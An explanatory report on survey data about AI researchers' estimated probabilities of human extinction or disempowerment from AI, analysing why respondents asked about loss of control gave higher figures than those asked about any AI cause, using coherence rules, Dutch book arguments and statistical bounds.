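# Inconsistent answers to survey questions about extinction and disempowerment from AI

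## The surveys and their four risk questions

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked, in several versions, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disempowerment of humanity, and the answers are inconsistent. Researchers who were asked about humans failing to control advanced AI, and this causing such a catastrophe, gave a higher probability than researchers who were asked about AI causing one in any way. The second event includes the first, so no single person could sensibly give both answers. The versions also differ in how much time they allow and in how they describe the outcome. Some comparisons between these versions give the expected results, but others also look odd.

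The evidence comes mainly from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led all four rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, first reported the 2023 round in full. The final version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 and reports both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

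AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results, but the figures for comparing one wording with another come from the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Sandle (2026) described a newer survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a policy preference, so it can't be compared with the ESPAI probabilities.

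### Who took part

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other half were allocated to a different survey. AI Impacts received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*), and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, and the rest yielded 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Where Grace and colleagues compared them, researchers from the added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the added venues probably explain little of any change between the years.

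With a response rate of 15%, people who were worried about AI, or people who were not, could be overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to limit this by describing the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, with no mention of risk, and in 2023 by paying respondents $50 each. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people working in industry made up a smaller share of respondents than of non-respondents. Most of the traits that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant association with people's answers about when highly capable AI would arrive or how it would turn out.

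The survey also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top option, "a great deal". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The 5% figure is therefore unlikely to result from a large number of respondents who were already very worried about AI.

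Non-response matters less for comparing the wordings than for estimating the level of concern. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, answers to every version would be higher, but this alone would not raise one version more than another, because the survey assigned the versions at random among people who had already started. Few people dropped out afterwards. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a given question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions.

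### The wording of the questions

The *overall-impact question*, the oldest of the four, dates from 2016. It begins: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." The survey defines HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider what machines could feasibly do, whether or not anyone used them to do it. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption. In the 2022 forecast, the 50% date was 2060.

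Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and consider its impact "on humanity, in the long run". They are asked, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be", and they answer by dividing 100% among five categories. The first is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example. The next three are good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance, and the last is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". People quote the percentage that a respondent gives the last category as a risk estimate.

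Because the "e.g." makes extinction only an example, one respondent may reserve the category for human extinction while another includes a long dictatorship or an economic collapse. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explained that she added two questions that mention extinction explicitly because the level of badness seemed ambiguous in retrospect. A third followed in 2023.

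All three explicit questions begin with "What probability do you put on", name a cause, and then describe the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows.

- In the *any-cause question*, the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit.
- In the *loss-of-control question*, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
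- In the *100-year question*, the cause is "future AI advances" once more, and the sentence ends with "within the next 100 years".

None of these questions is about extinction alone, although reports of the results often describe them that way. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people are still alive in them. As a result, readers can't tell how much of a given answer is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. The three explicit questions also don't tell respondents to assume HLMI. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can let that doubt lower their answer to the any-cause question, but has to set it aside for the overall-impact question.

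Grace and colleagues give a shared purpose for all three variants, which is to find out how concerning the different scenarios are, what respondents expect to happen, and how much the wording matters. AI Impacts mentions the 100-year limit as an example of a variation that lets it check whether people's views are robust. It had reason to check, since seemingly harmless changes in format had produced large effects in earlier rounds. In 2022, respondents who estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability produced a combined forecast with the 50% point 29 years away. Among those who instead estimated the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, it was 46 years away.

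### Who got which question

The 2023 survey asked the overall-impact question of everyone who got that far, and they had to answer it to continue. Near the end, each respondent got only one of the three explicit questions, assigned at random. About half got the any-cause question, and about a quarter got each of the others. Survey researchers call this design a *split sample*.

Each respondent answered only one of the explicit questions, so inconsistency among those questions can appear only between groups. For example, no respondent gave a higher number for loss of control than for any cause, because no respondent answered both. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their opinions, so a gap between their answers must come from either the wording or chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the groups get larger. The same respondents also answered the overall-impact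 question, so each person's answer to it can be checked for consistency with their answer to the explicit question. A difference between those two answers may also be partly due to their order, with up to 15 minutes of other questions in between.

The 2022 survey had no 100-year version, and far fewer people answered the other two. Of its 738 respondents, 149 answered the any-cause question and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, so more than half answered neither.

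### The answers

The *mean* is the ordinary average, and the *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The two are far apart on these questions because many respondents gave low numbers and a few gave high ones. For example, if five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 64% answer.

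The *standard deviation* measures how widely the answers scatter around the mean. The *interquartile range* measures spread but leaves out the extremes. It is the difference between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. For the any-cause question it is 19 percentage points. The lower of those two answers must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one is between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of the researchers therefore put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 20% or higher, while half put it at 5% or lower.

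| Question | Year | N | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 |
| Any cause | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 |
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 14% | – | 5% | – |
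| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 9.0% | – | 5% | – |

N is the number of answers, and the two measures of spread are in percentage points. The dashes appear because Grace and colleagues tabulate the spread only for the three explicit questions.

The explicit questions drew almost the same answers in both years, even though the 2023 groups were several times larger. Answers to the overall-impact question changed more. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put at least 10% on "extremely bad" fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 51% of those who got the loss-of-control question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the any-cause question, 41% for the 100-year question and 38% for the overall-impact question. The overall-impact question had the lowest share even though its "extremely bad"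 category seems on its face to cover the most outcomes.

The median is a coarse measure here because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Few people give answers between 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can leave the median unchanged or double it. The means change more smoothly, but a few very high answers can raise them substantially.

In both years, the median for loss of control was twice the median for any cause, and the mean was also higher, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe. Grace noticed this as soon as the 2022 results came in and called the loss-of-control figure "weirdly more" than the general one. She guessed that this might just be because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

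## What consistent answers would have to satisfy

To judge whether chance explains the high loss-of-control figure, it helps to know what consistent answers would look like, both for one person and for groups whose members each answered a single question.

Nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, so consistency depends on how one person's answers fit together. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a study of how people judge probabilities, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event. A researcher who says 0.1% and a colleague who says 90% can therefore both be *coherent*, meaning that each person's probabilities, taken together, obey the rules of probability.

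### The containment rule

If event B happens whenever event A does, the probability of A can't exceed the probability of B. *Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew, 2020) uses height as an example: nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the same person is taller than five feet.

The proof needs only two axioms of probability. No probability is negative, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Split B into A and the rest of B. These two parts can't both happen, so

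P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

The last term is at least zero, so P(B) is at least P(A). Tversky and Kahneman add that the rule also holds in several rival theories of uncertain belief, including some that use an upper and a lower probability instead of a single number. Having an opinion too vague for exact figures therefore doesn't exempt a researcher from the rule.

The best-known argument for obeying such rules concerns bets. It goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the modern form. If a researcher gives a 5% probability to AI causing a catastrophe in any way and 10% to it causing one through loss of control, a ticket that pays 100 dollars in the first case is worth 5 dollars to the researcher, and one that pays 100 dollars only in the second is worth 10. The researcher should therefore be willing to sell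 the first ticket for 5 dollars and buy the second for 10, which loses 5 dollars before anything happens.

| What happens | Ticket bought (loss of control) | Ticket sold (any cause) | Net result, including prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Catastrophe from loss of control | +100 | −100 | −5 |
| Catastrophe from another AI cause | 0 | −100 | −105 |

The researcher loses in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the term "coherent" for beliefs that don't expose their holder to one. Two later proofs from 1955 established the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

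The researcher's prices are mistaken whether or not anyone trades, because the 10-dollar ticket pays in only some of the cases where the 5-dollar ticket does. But the argument is weak as advice about money. The researcher can refuse to bet, nobody could collect on human extinction, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both bets would give the researcher a certain gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly concludes that the trouble with incoherence can't be that it will lead to losses.

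In the survey, however, the 5 and the 10 are the medians of two different groups. A bookmaker could buy the any-cause ticket from someone in one group for 5 dollars and sell the loss-of-control ticket to someone in the other for 10. The bookmaker would be sure to profit, but neither customer would be sure to lose, since each made only one bet, at a price they thought fair. A bookmaker could do the same with any two people who disagree. Concluding that individuals are inconsistent therefore also depends on the random assignment.

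### Applying the rule to the four questions

For causes, the rule requires that a person's loss-of-control answer be no higher than their any-cause answer. This assumes that the person counts a failure to control AI systems as one of the ways "future AI advances" could cause the catastrophe. That is the natural reading, since those systems would be products of the advances. But a respondent who sees the human failure, rather than AI, as the cause might leave such cases out of their any-cause answer. The rule also assumes that respondents estimate the chance both that humans lose control and that this causes a catastrophe. Someone who puts 20% on losing control and 50% on catastrophe once that has happened should answer 10%, but they may write 50% if they take the loss of control for granted.

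When applied to time, the rule requires the 100-year answer to be no higher than the any-cause answer, because a catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. This assumes that respondents take the missing time limit literally. Someone who reads the any-cause question as covering only the next few decades could coherently give it a lower number than the 100-year question. Grace and colleagues applied a similar rule when they cleaned the 2023 data. For milestones such as HLMI, each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers found that 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, and removed those answers as errors.

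No such rule orders the loss-of-control question and the 100-year question. A loss of control that ends in catastrophe 150 years from now belongs only to the first, while a catastrophe in 2060 from an engineered virus that someone deliberately made with AI belongs only to the second. Two invented researchers can agree on the total risk, both be coherent, and still rank the two questions in opposite ways:

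| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, within 100 years | 4% | 4% |
| Loss of control, later | 5% | 1% |
| Another AI cause, within 100 years | 1% | 5% |
| Another AI cause, later | 2% | 2% |
| **Loss-of-control answer** (first two rows) | 9% | 5% |
| **100-year answer** (first and third rows) | 5% | 9% |
| **Any-cause answer** (all four rows) | 12% | 12% |

The higher survey figures for loss of control than for the 100-year question are therefore not a violation in themselves.

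The overall-impact question needs more than containment, because respondents answer it on the assumption that HLMI will exist. Let H stand for HLMI existing at some point, X for the any-cause catastrophe, and P(X | H) for the probability of X given H. A coherent any-cause answer is then a weighted average over futures with and without HLMI:

P(X) = P(X | H) P(H) + P(X | not H) P(not H).

The overall-impact question also gives the respondent's probability of an "extremely bad" outcome given H. P(X | H) can't exceed this probability as long as the respondent reads "assume" as "given that", counts extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and, if HLMI exists, includes any AI-caused catastrophe in its overall impact.

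An any-cause answer below the "extremely bad" figure is always consistent, since the respondent may doubt that HLMI will exist or may have other terrible outcomes in mind. An answer above it is consistent only if the respondent thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely without HLMI than with it. Suppose someone puts 5% on "extremely bad", is 90% sure that HLMI will exist, and gives 8% to the any-cause question. Futures with HLMI can account for at most 4.5 of the 8 percentage points (90% of 5). The other 3.5 must come from the 10% of futures without it, so this person has to put at least a 35% chance on AI catastrophe in those futures. That is high but possible, because less capable AI might wipe out humanity before anyone builds HLMI. If they are 95% sure of HLMI, the required figure is 65%, and at 97% it exceeds 100%, so no coherent set of beliefs fits the answers.

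### Testing one person's rule on two groups

In what Tversky and Kahneman call an *indirect test*, one group judges the narrower event and another judges the broader one. In one of their tests, 52 people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another 53 people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

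Suppose each respondent has an answer they would give to the narrow question and an answer they would give to the broad one, though the survey records only one of them. A respondent is *inconsistent* if their narrow answer is the higher of the two. If nobody is inconsistent, everyone who would give at least 10% on the narrow question would also give at least 10% on the broad one, so the first group can't be larger than the second.

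The same argument works at every other threshold, so the share of answers at or above any threshold must be at least as large for the broad question as for the narrow one. Statisticians say that the broad question's answers *stochastically dominate* the narrow question's. Each quantile of the broad answers, including the median and the quartiles, must then be at least as high as the same quantile of the narrow answers. The same is true of the mean, since nobody's broad number is lower than their narrow one. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the recorded answers should show this order too, apart from sampling error.

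In this kind of test, some rating scales can make consistent beliefs look inconsistent. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, asked people to rate the size of a single number on a slider from "very very small" to "very very large". On average, the group that saw −2 rated it larger than another group rated 2. Surely no participant believed that −2 is larger than 2. People who saw −2 probably compared it with other negative numbers, among which it is fairly large.

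The survey answers are less open to this objection because 10% means one chance in ten whatever the event, while "large" has no fixed unit. But a respondent with no settled number in mind may still turn a vague sense of "unlikely" into 5% after one wording and 10% after another. This person is inconsistent in the sense defined above, though they might well correct one answer on seeing the two questions together. A split sample can't show how many people would do this.

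### The smallest possible share of inconsistent respondents

When the answers are out of order, the size of the gap sets a minimum for how many people are inconsistent. Choose a threshold t, such as 10%. Some respondents would be at or above t on the narrow question but below it on the broad one. Let U be their share; all of them are inconsistent. Others would be below t on the narrow question and at or above it on the broad one. Let D be their share; none of them is inconsistent. Everybody else is on the same side of t both times and adds equally to both totals. So

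(share at or above t on the narrow question) − (share at or above t on the broad question) = U − D.

D can't be negative, so U and the total share of inconsistent respondents are each at least as large as the difference between the two shares.

Here is an example with invented answers from two groups of 100 people.

| Answer | Any cause: number giving it | Loss of control: number giving it | Any cause: at or above | Loss of control: at or above | Difference |
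|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 20% | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The medians are 5% and 10%. Each row gives a lower bound on the share of respondents who are inconsistent, and the highest is 15%, if the groups represent the population exactly. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied the equivalent problem for experiments in which each person gets only one of two treatments, such as two versions of a website. If the wording is the treatment, one of the paper's theorems implies that the largest difference is the best lower bound the two groups can provide.

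The same theorem gives an upper bound of 75% in this example. A quarter of respondents would give 1% on loss of control, and they can't be inconsistent because nobody gave less than 1% on the any-cause question. The other three quarters could all be inconsistent. So the share of inconsistent respondents could be anywhere from 15% to 75%, even before accounting for sampling error.

I expect the true figure to be above the minimum in a case like this, because the minimum requires D to be zero. Consistent respondents who take other AI risks seriously should give a lower number for loss of control alone than for all causes combined, and some of their answers should drop below the threshold as a result. If 10% of respondents would do that here, 25% must cross the threshold in the wrong direction to produce the 15-point gap.

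Sampling error can make the observed gap too large or too small. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the 15-point difference (roughly, the typical size of the error from random assignment) is about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 2 points. An analyst who looks at the data and then picks the threshold with the largest gap will also tend to pick a gap that chance has widened, so analysts should either fix the threshold beforehand or correct for having searched over several thresholds.

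The median can be twice as high on the narrow question as on the broad one even if very few people are inconsistent. Suppose 49 out of 100 people give 10% on the broad question and 51 give 5%, while on the narrow question 51 give 10% and 49 give 5%. The median rises from 5% to 10%, but the lower bound on the share of people with inconsistent answers is only 2%.

### What two groups leave hidden

The bound can't be used to identify inconsistent respondents. A person who answered 10% for loss of control might have answered 20% for any cause, or 5%, and the data don't show which.

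Answers in the right order also don't prove that people are consistent. If U and D are equal, their difference is zero however large they are. Kallus describes a website test in which half of users click under both the old version and the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Similarly, if half of each survey group gave at least 10%, the wording might have made no difference or might have moved every respondent across the line.

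Researchers can learn more if the wording pushes everyone in the same direction. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider a company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose that 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. If the default can only pull people towards itself, then 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. That assumption is hard to defend for the risk questions, because mentioning loss of control may raise some people's answers, while consistent people who worry about other causes should lower theirs. Without it, researchers can only put bounds on the size of each group.

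Background information about respondents can tighten the bounds. Suppose half the sample works in industry and half in academia. At the 10% threshold, the share for loss of control exceeds the share for any cause by 20 percentage points in industry but falls short of it by 10 points in academia. When the groups are pooled, the academic responses offset half of the industry difference, leaving a difference of 5 points and a lower bound of 5%. Analyzing the groups separately raises the lower bound to 10% of the whole sample, because at least 20% of the industry researchers must be inconsistent.

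### Why medians of separate causes need not add up

For one coherent person, the probability of catastrophe from any AI cause is the probability of catastrophe from loss of control plus the probability of catastrophe from all other AI causes, provided that the two categories don't overlap. If everyone answers coherently, the means add up in the same way. The medians often don't, as three invented researchers show:

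| | Loss of control | Other AI causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Third researcher | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Median** | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Each row adds up, but the medians for the parts come to 2% and the median for the whole is 10%, because the first two researchers worry about different things. The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the three pairs of answers were 0% and 10%, 10% and 0%, and 10% and 10%, the median would be 10% for each part and 10% for the whole.

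Even when every respondent is coherent, the medians for loss of control and for the remaining causes can add up to more than the median for any cause. Subtracting the median for loss of control from the median for any cause therefore doesn't necessarily give the median for the remaining causes. But the median for loss of control can't exceed the median for any cause unless some respondents are incoherent, and the same is true of the median for the remaining causes.

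## Loss of control rated likelier than catastrophe from any cause

In both years, the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers than the group asked about any cause, although consistent answers would have been lower or equal. The means differed by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%) and by 3.2 points in 2023 (19.4% against 16.2%), and the medians were 10% and 5% in both years. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the explicit questions "mostly consistent", and the numbers are fairly close, but they are in the wrong order, which needs an explanation unless it arose by chance from who got which question.

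### Could it be chance?

Grace suggested in 2022 that the reversal might arise because different people answered the two questions, which in effect attributes it to chance. The published means, standard deviations and group sizes are enough to test this. This report's author, not AI Impacts, did the calculations in this section.

If two groups have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and contain n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference between their means is

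SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

For 2023 this comes to √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321), or about 1.2 points. The gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large, a ratio called *t*. If the wording made no difference to the average answer, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in fewer than one survey in a hundred.

| | Gap in means (points) | Standard error | t | 95% confidence interval | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
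|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.75 | −0.6 to 10.2 | 8% |
| 2023 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 5.5 | 0.7% |
| Both years | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 0.2% |

The last row gives more weight to 2023 because that year's estimate is more precise. It also treats the two years as independent, which isn't quite right, since some researchers may have taken both surveys. Rounding in the published figures matters little, since the unrounded values could only put t for 2023 between about 2.5 and 2.8.

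The 2022 result alone is weak evidence. Each group had only about 150 people, and Grace noticed the reversal after the results were in. Anyone who looks through a long survey for oddities will find a few that are due to chance. But the reversal was already known by the time of the 2023 survey, and it appeared again there in much larger groups. So I think chance is an unlikely explanation, though a t of 2.7 doesn't rule it out.

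The test is also lenient, because it compares the gap with zero. Consistent respondents would produce a gap of zero only if they thought every AI catastrophe would come from loss of control. If they gave any other cause some probability, their mean for loss of control should be lower than their mean for catastrophe from any cause.

ESPAI respondents seem to take other causes seriously. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. This scenario came above both scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals in the ranking by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). A scenario can be very concerning without being likely or threatening extinction. But if respondents attribute a quarter of the total risk to causes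 other than loss of control, consistent answers would have a loss-of-control mean of about 12%. The actual mean is more than 7 points higher, a difference of about six standard errors.

Random assignment makes the groups alike when people see the question, but some people then skip it. If unconcerned researchers were especially likely to skip the loss-of-control version, its mean would be too high. This could explain only part of the gap. AI Impacts reports that each of the normal questions in 2023 was answered by at least 90% of those who saw it. Even if 10% skipped the loss-of-control question and would all have answered 0%, and nobody skipped the any-cause question, the loss-of-control mean would fall only to 17.5%, still above the any-cause mean of 16.2%.

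### What the skewed answers do to the test

Most of the answers are low and a few are very high, but this skew doesn't invalidate the test, which requires the averages of repeated samples, not the individual answers, to follow a bell curve. Averages of several hundred answers between 0 and 100 come close to a bell curve even when the answers are badly skewed. The approximation is rougher with 150 answers, so the 8% for 2022 is less exact than the figure for 2023.

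The more serious problem is that a few people can account for much of a difference in means. Suppose that 24 of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group answered 100% but would have answered 10% to the any-cause question. Those 24, under 4% of the group, would produce the entire 3.2-point gap even if the wording affected no one else. The published means don't show whether this happened or whether answers rose slightly across the whole group.

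An analyst could use the individual answers to test whether chance might explain the 3.2-point difference. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, as project vmdny. The analyst could shuffle the labels "loss of control" and "any cause" among the respondents thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by 3.2 points or more. This *permutation test* makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The analyst could also compare ranks instead of percentages, which would limit the influence of very high answers such as 100%.

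Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but that analysis is about when AI will be able to automate tasks and occupations. Its code is open source, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to use it on the data. A permutation test of the two risk questions would take much less work than Adamczewski's reanalysis.

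### Why the median doubled

The median for loss of control was twice the median for catastrophe from any cause (10% against 5%), but the means were much closer. The loss-of-control mean was 31% higher than the any-cause mean in 2022 and 20% higher in 2023. The medians exaggerate the difference because so many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%.

AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three explicit questions from 2023 and found that the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%. So at least 130 or so of the 2,637 answers, ranked just below the middle, were exactly 5%. Somewhat above the middle, the answers jump to 10%. Whether a group's median is 5% or 10% therefore depends on whether slightly less or slightly more than half of its members gave at least 10%.

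In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from any cause, and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control. Grace and colleagues describe these respondents as giving more than 10%, but the figures must include answers of exactly 10%, because the median answer for loss of control was 10% and no more than half of a group can be above its own median. The two shares are only about 4 points apart but happen to fall on opposite sides of 50%.

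The loss-of-control median was close to being 5%. Of the 661 people who answered, 340 (51.4%) gave at least 10%. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. If the true share among all AI researchers were exactly 51.4% and AI Impacts surveyed a new group of 661, the median would come out below 10% about one time in four. Grace was therefore right in 2022 to point out how near the median was to the divide, and the return of the 5% and 10% medians in 2023 adds little to the evidence from the means.

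But respondents near the divide account for little of the gap in means. If about 4.4% of respondents answer 10% instead of 5%, the mean rises by only about 0.2 points (4.4% of 5 points). The other 3 points of the 2023 gap must come from elsewhere in the distribution, probably from the higher answers.

The interquartile ranges support this. The upper quartile for any cause is between 19% and 24%. For loss of control, the interquartile range is 29 points and the median is 10%, so the lower quartile is between 0% and 10% and the upper quartile is between 29% and 39%. The upper quartile is at least 5 points higher for loss of control than for any cause, and the same calculation gives the same result for 2022. This is also a reversal, because every quantile should be at least as high for the broader question. People tend to choose round numbers here too, so the exact size of the difference is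 not very reliable. Still, the doubled median exaggerates how much the wording changed answers in the middle of the group, and it doesn't measure the larger differences among more worried researchers.

The reversal complicates AI Impacts' own reading of the medians. It treats answers to the narrower questions as lower limits: if researchers put at least 5% on catastrophe from a more specific cause, or within 100 years, they must put at least 5% on catastrophe from any AI cause at any time. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median implies an any-cause median of at least 10%, but the people who answered the any-cause question had a median of 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges in the same FAQ that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings. The inconsistency doesn't affect the claim that the typical researcher gives at least 5%, since every version had a median of 5% or more.

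### How many respondents must be inconsistent

At the 10% threshold, the 2023 shares were 51.4% and 47%, so at least about 4% of respondents were inconsistent. The shares for the three explicit questions range from 41.2% to 51.4%, but that 10-point spread can't be used to calculate this minimum, because the lowest figure is for the 100-year question, which leaves out later catastrophes.

Even the 4% is uncertain, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 9 points, so the data at this threshold alone don't quite rule out that everyone was consistent.

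The means give a slightly lower but more secure bound on the share of inconsistent respondents. A respondent can rate loss of control at most 100 points above catastrophe from any cause, by answering 100% and 0%. The mean for loss of control is 3.2 points higher, so at least 3.2% of respondents must be inconsistent. The confidence interval for this bound, 0.9% to 5.5%, excludes zero.

Hardly anyone can be that extreme, so the real share is probably much higher. Let u be the share of respondents who are inconsistent, and m the average number of points by which their loss-of-control answers exceed their any-cause answers. Consistent respondents can't raise the loss-of-control mean above the any-cause mean, so u × m must be at least 3.2 points. If m is 50 points, at least 6.4% of respondents are inconsistent. If m is 20 points, at least 16% are, and if it is 10 points, at least 32%.

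These figures still depend on the assumption that consistent people give the same answer to both questions. But consistent people who also worry about other causes would rate loss of control lower than catastrophe from any cause. If four in five respondents are consistent and rate it an average of 2 points lower, the remaining fifth would have to rate it an average of 24 points higher to produce the 3.2-point gap.

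The reversal could come from a small group who react very strongly to the wording or from a large group who react mildly. The published figures fit either explanation, and even the individual answers wouldn't show which is right, because nobody answered both questions.

### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

A similar pattern appeared between two small surveys of people who work on reducing risks from AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran one of them in August 2020 and described it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They invited 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that specialise in AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. In one question, they asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction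 of its potential, and counted it as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", one because humanity did not do enough technical research on AI safety, and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

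| Survey | Cause | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AI in general | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Too little technical safety research | 44 | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 44 | 30% | about 40% |

In an online discussion of the 2021 results, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey remarked that the 2020 answers should have been higher than the 2021 ones, because the 2020 question covered any cause, including deliberate misuse of AI and wars that AI made possible. Instead, the 2020 median was a third of the 2021 median for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

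Unlike ESPAI, these surveys did not randomly assign people to the two wordings, and their samples differed. Of the 27 people in the 2021 survey who named an employer, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. The MIRI respondents in 2021 were far more pessimistic than the rest, with a mean of 80% on the question about deployers' intentions. Excluding them and everyone who named no employer lowers the mean on that question to 28%, only 5 points above the 2020 mean. The median is then 26%, still well above the 2020 median, but it is based on only 22 people.

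The answer formats also differed. In 2021 people typed in a probability, while in 2020 they chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Such a list may make low answers seem normal.

The most important difference is in how large a loss counts. The person who ran the 2021 survey would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as "drastically less", while others take an existential catastrophe to mean losing nearly all of it. The 2021 questions may therefore have covered fewer causes but more outcomes, in which case neither event contains the other. Someone could coherently put 10% on AI destroying most of humanity's potential and 30% on AI systems destroying at least a tenth of it by not doing what their deployers intended.

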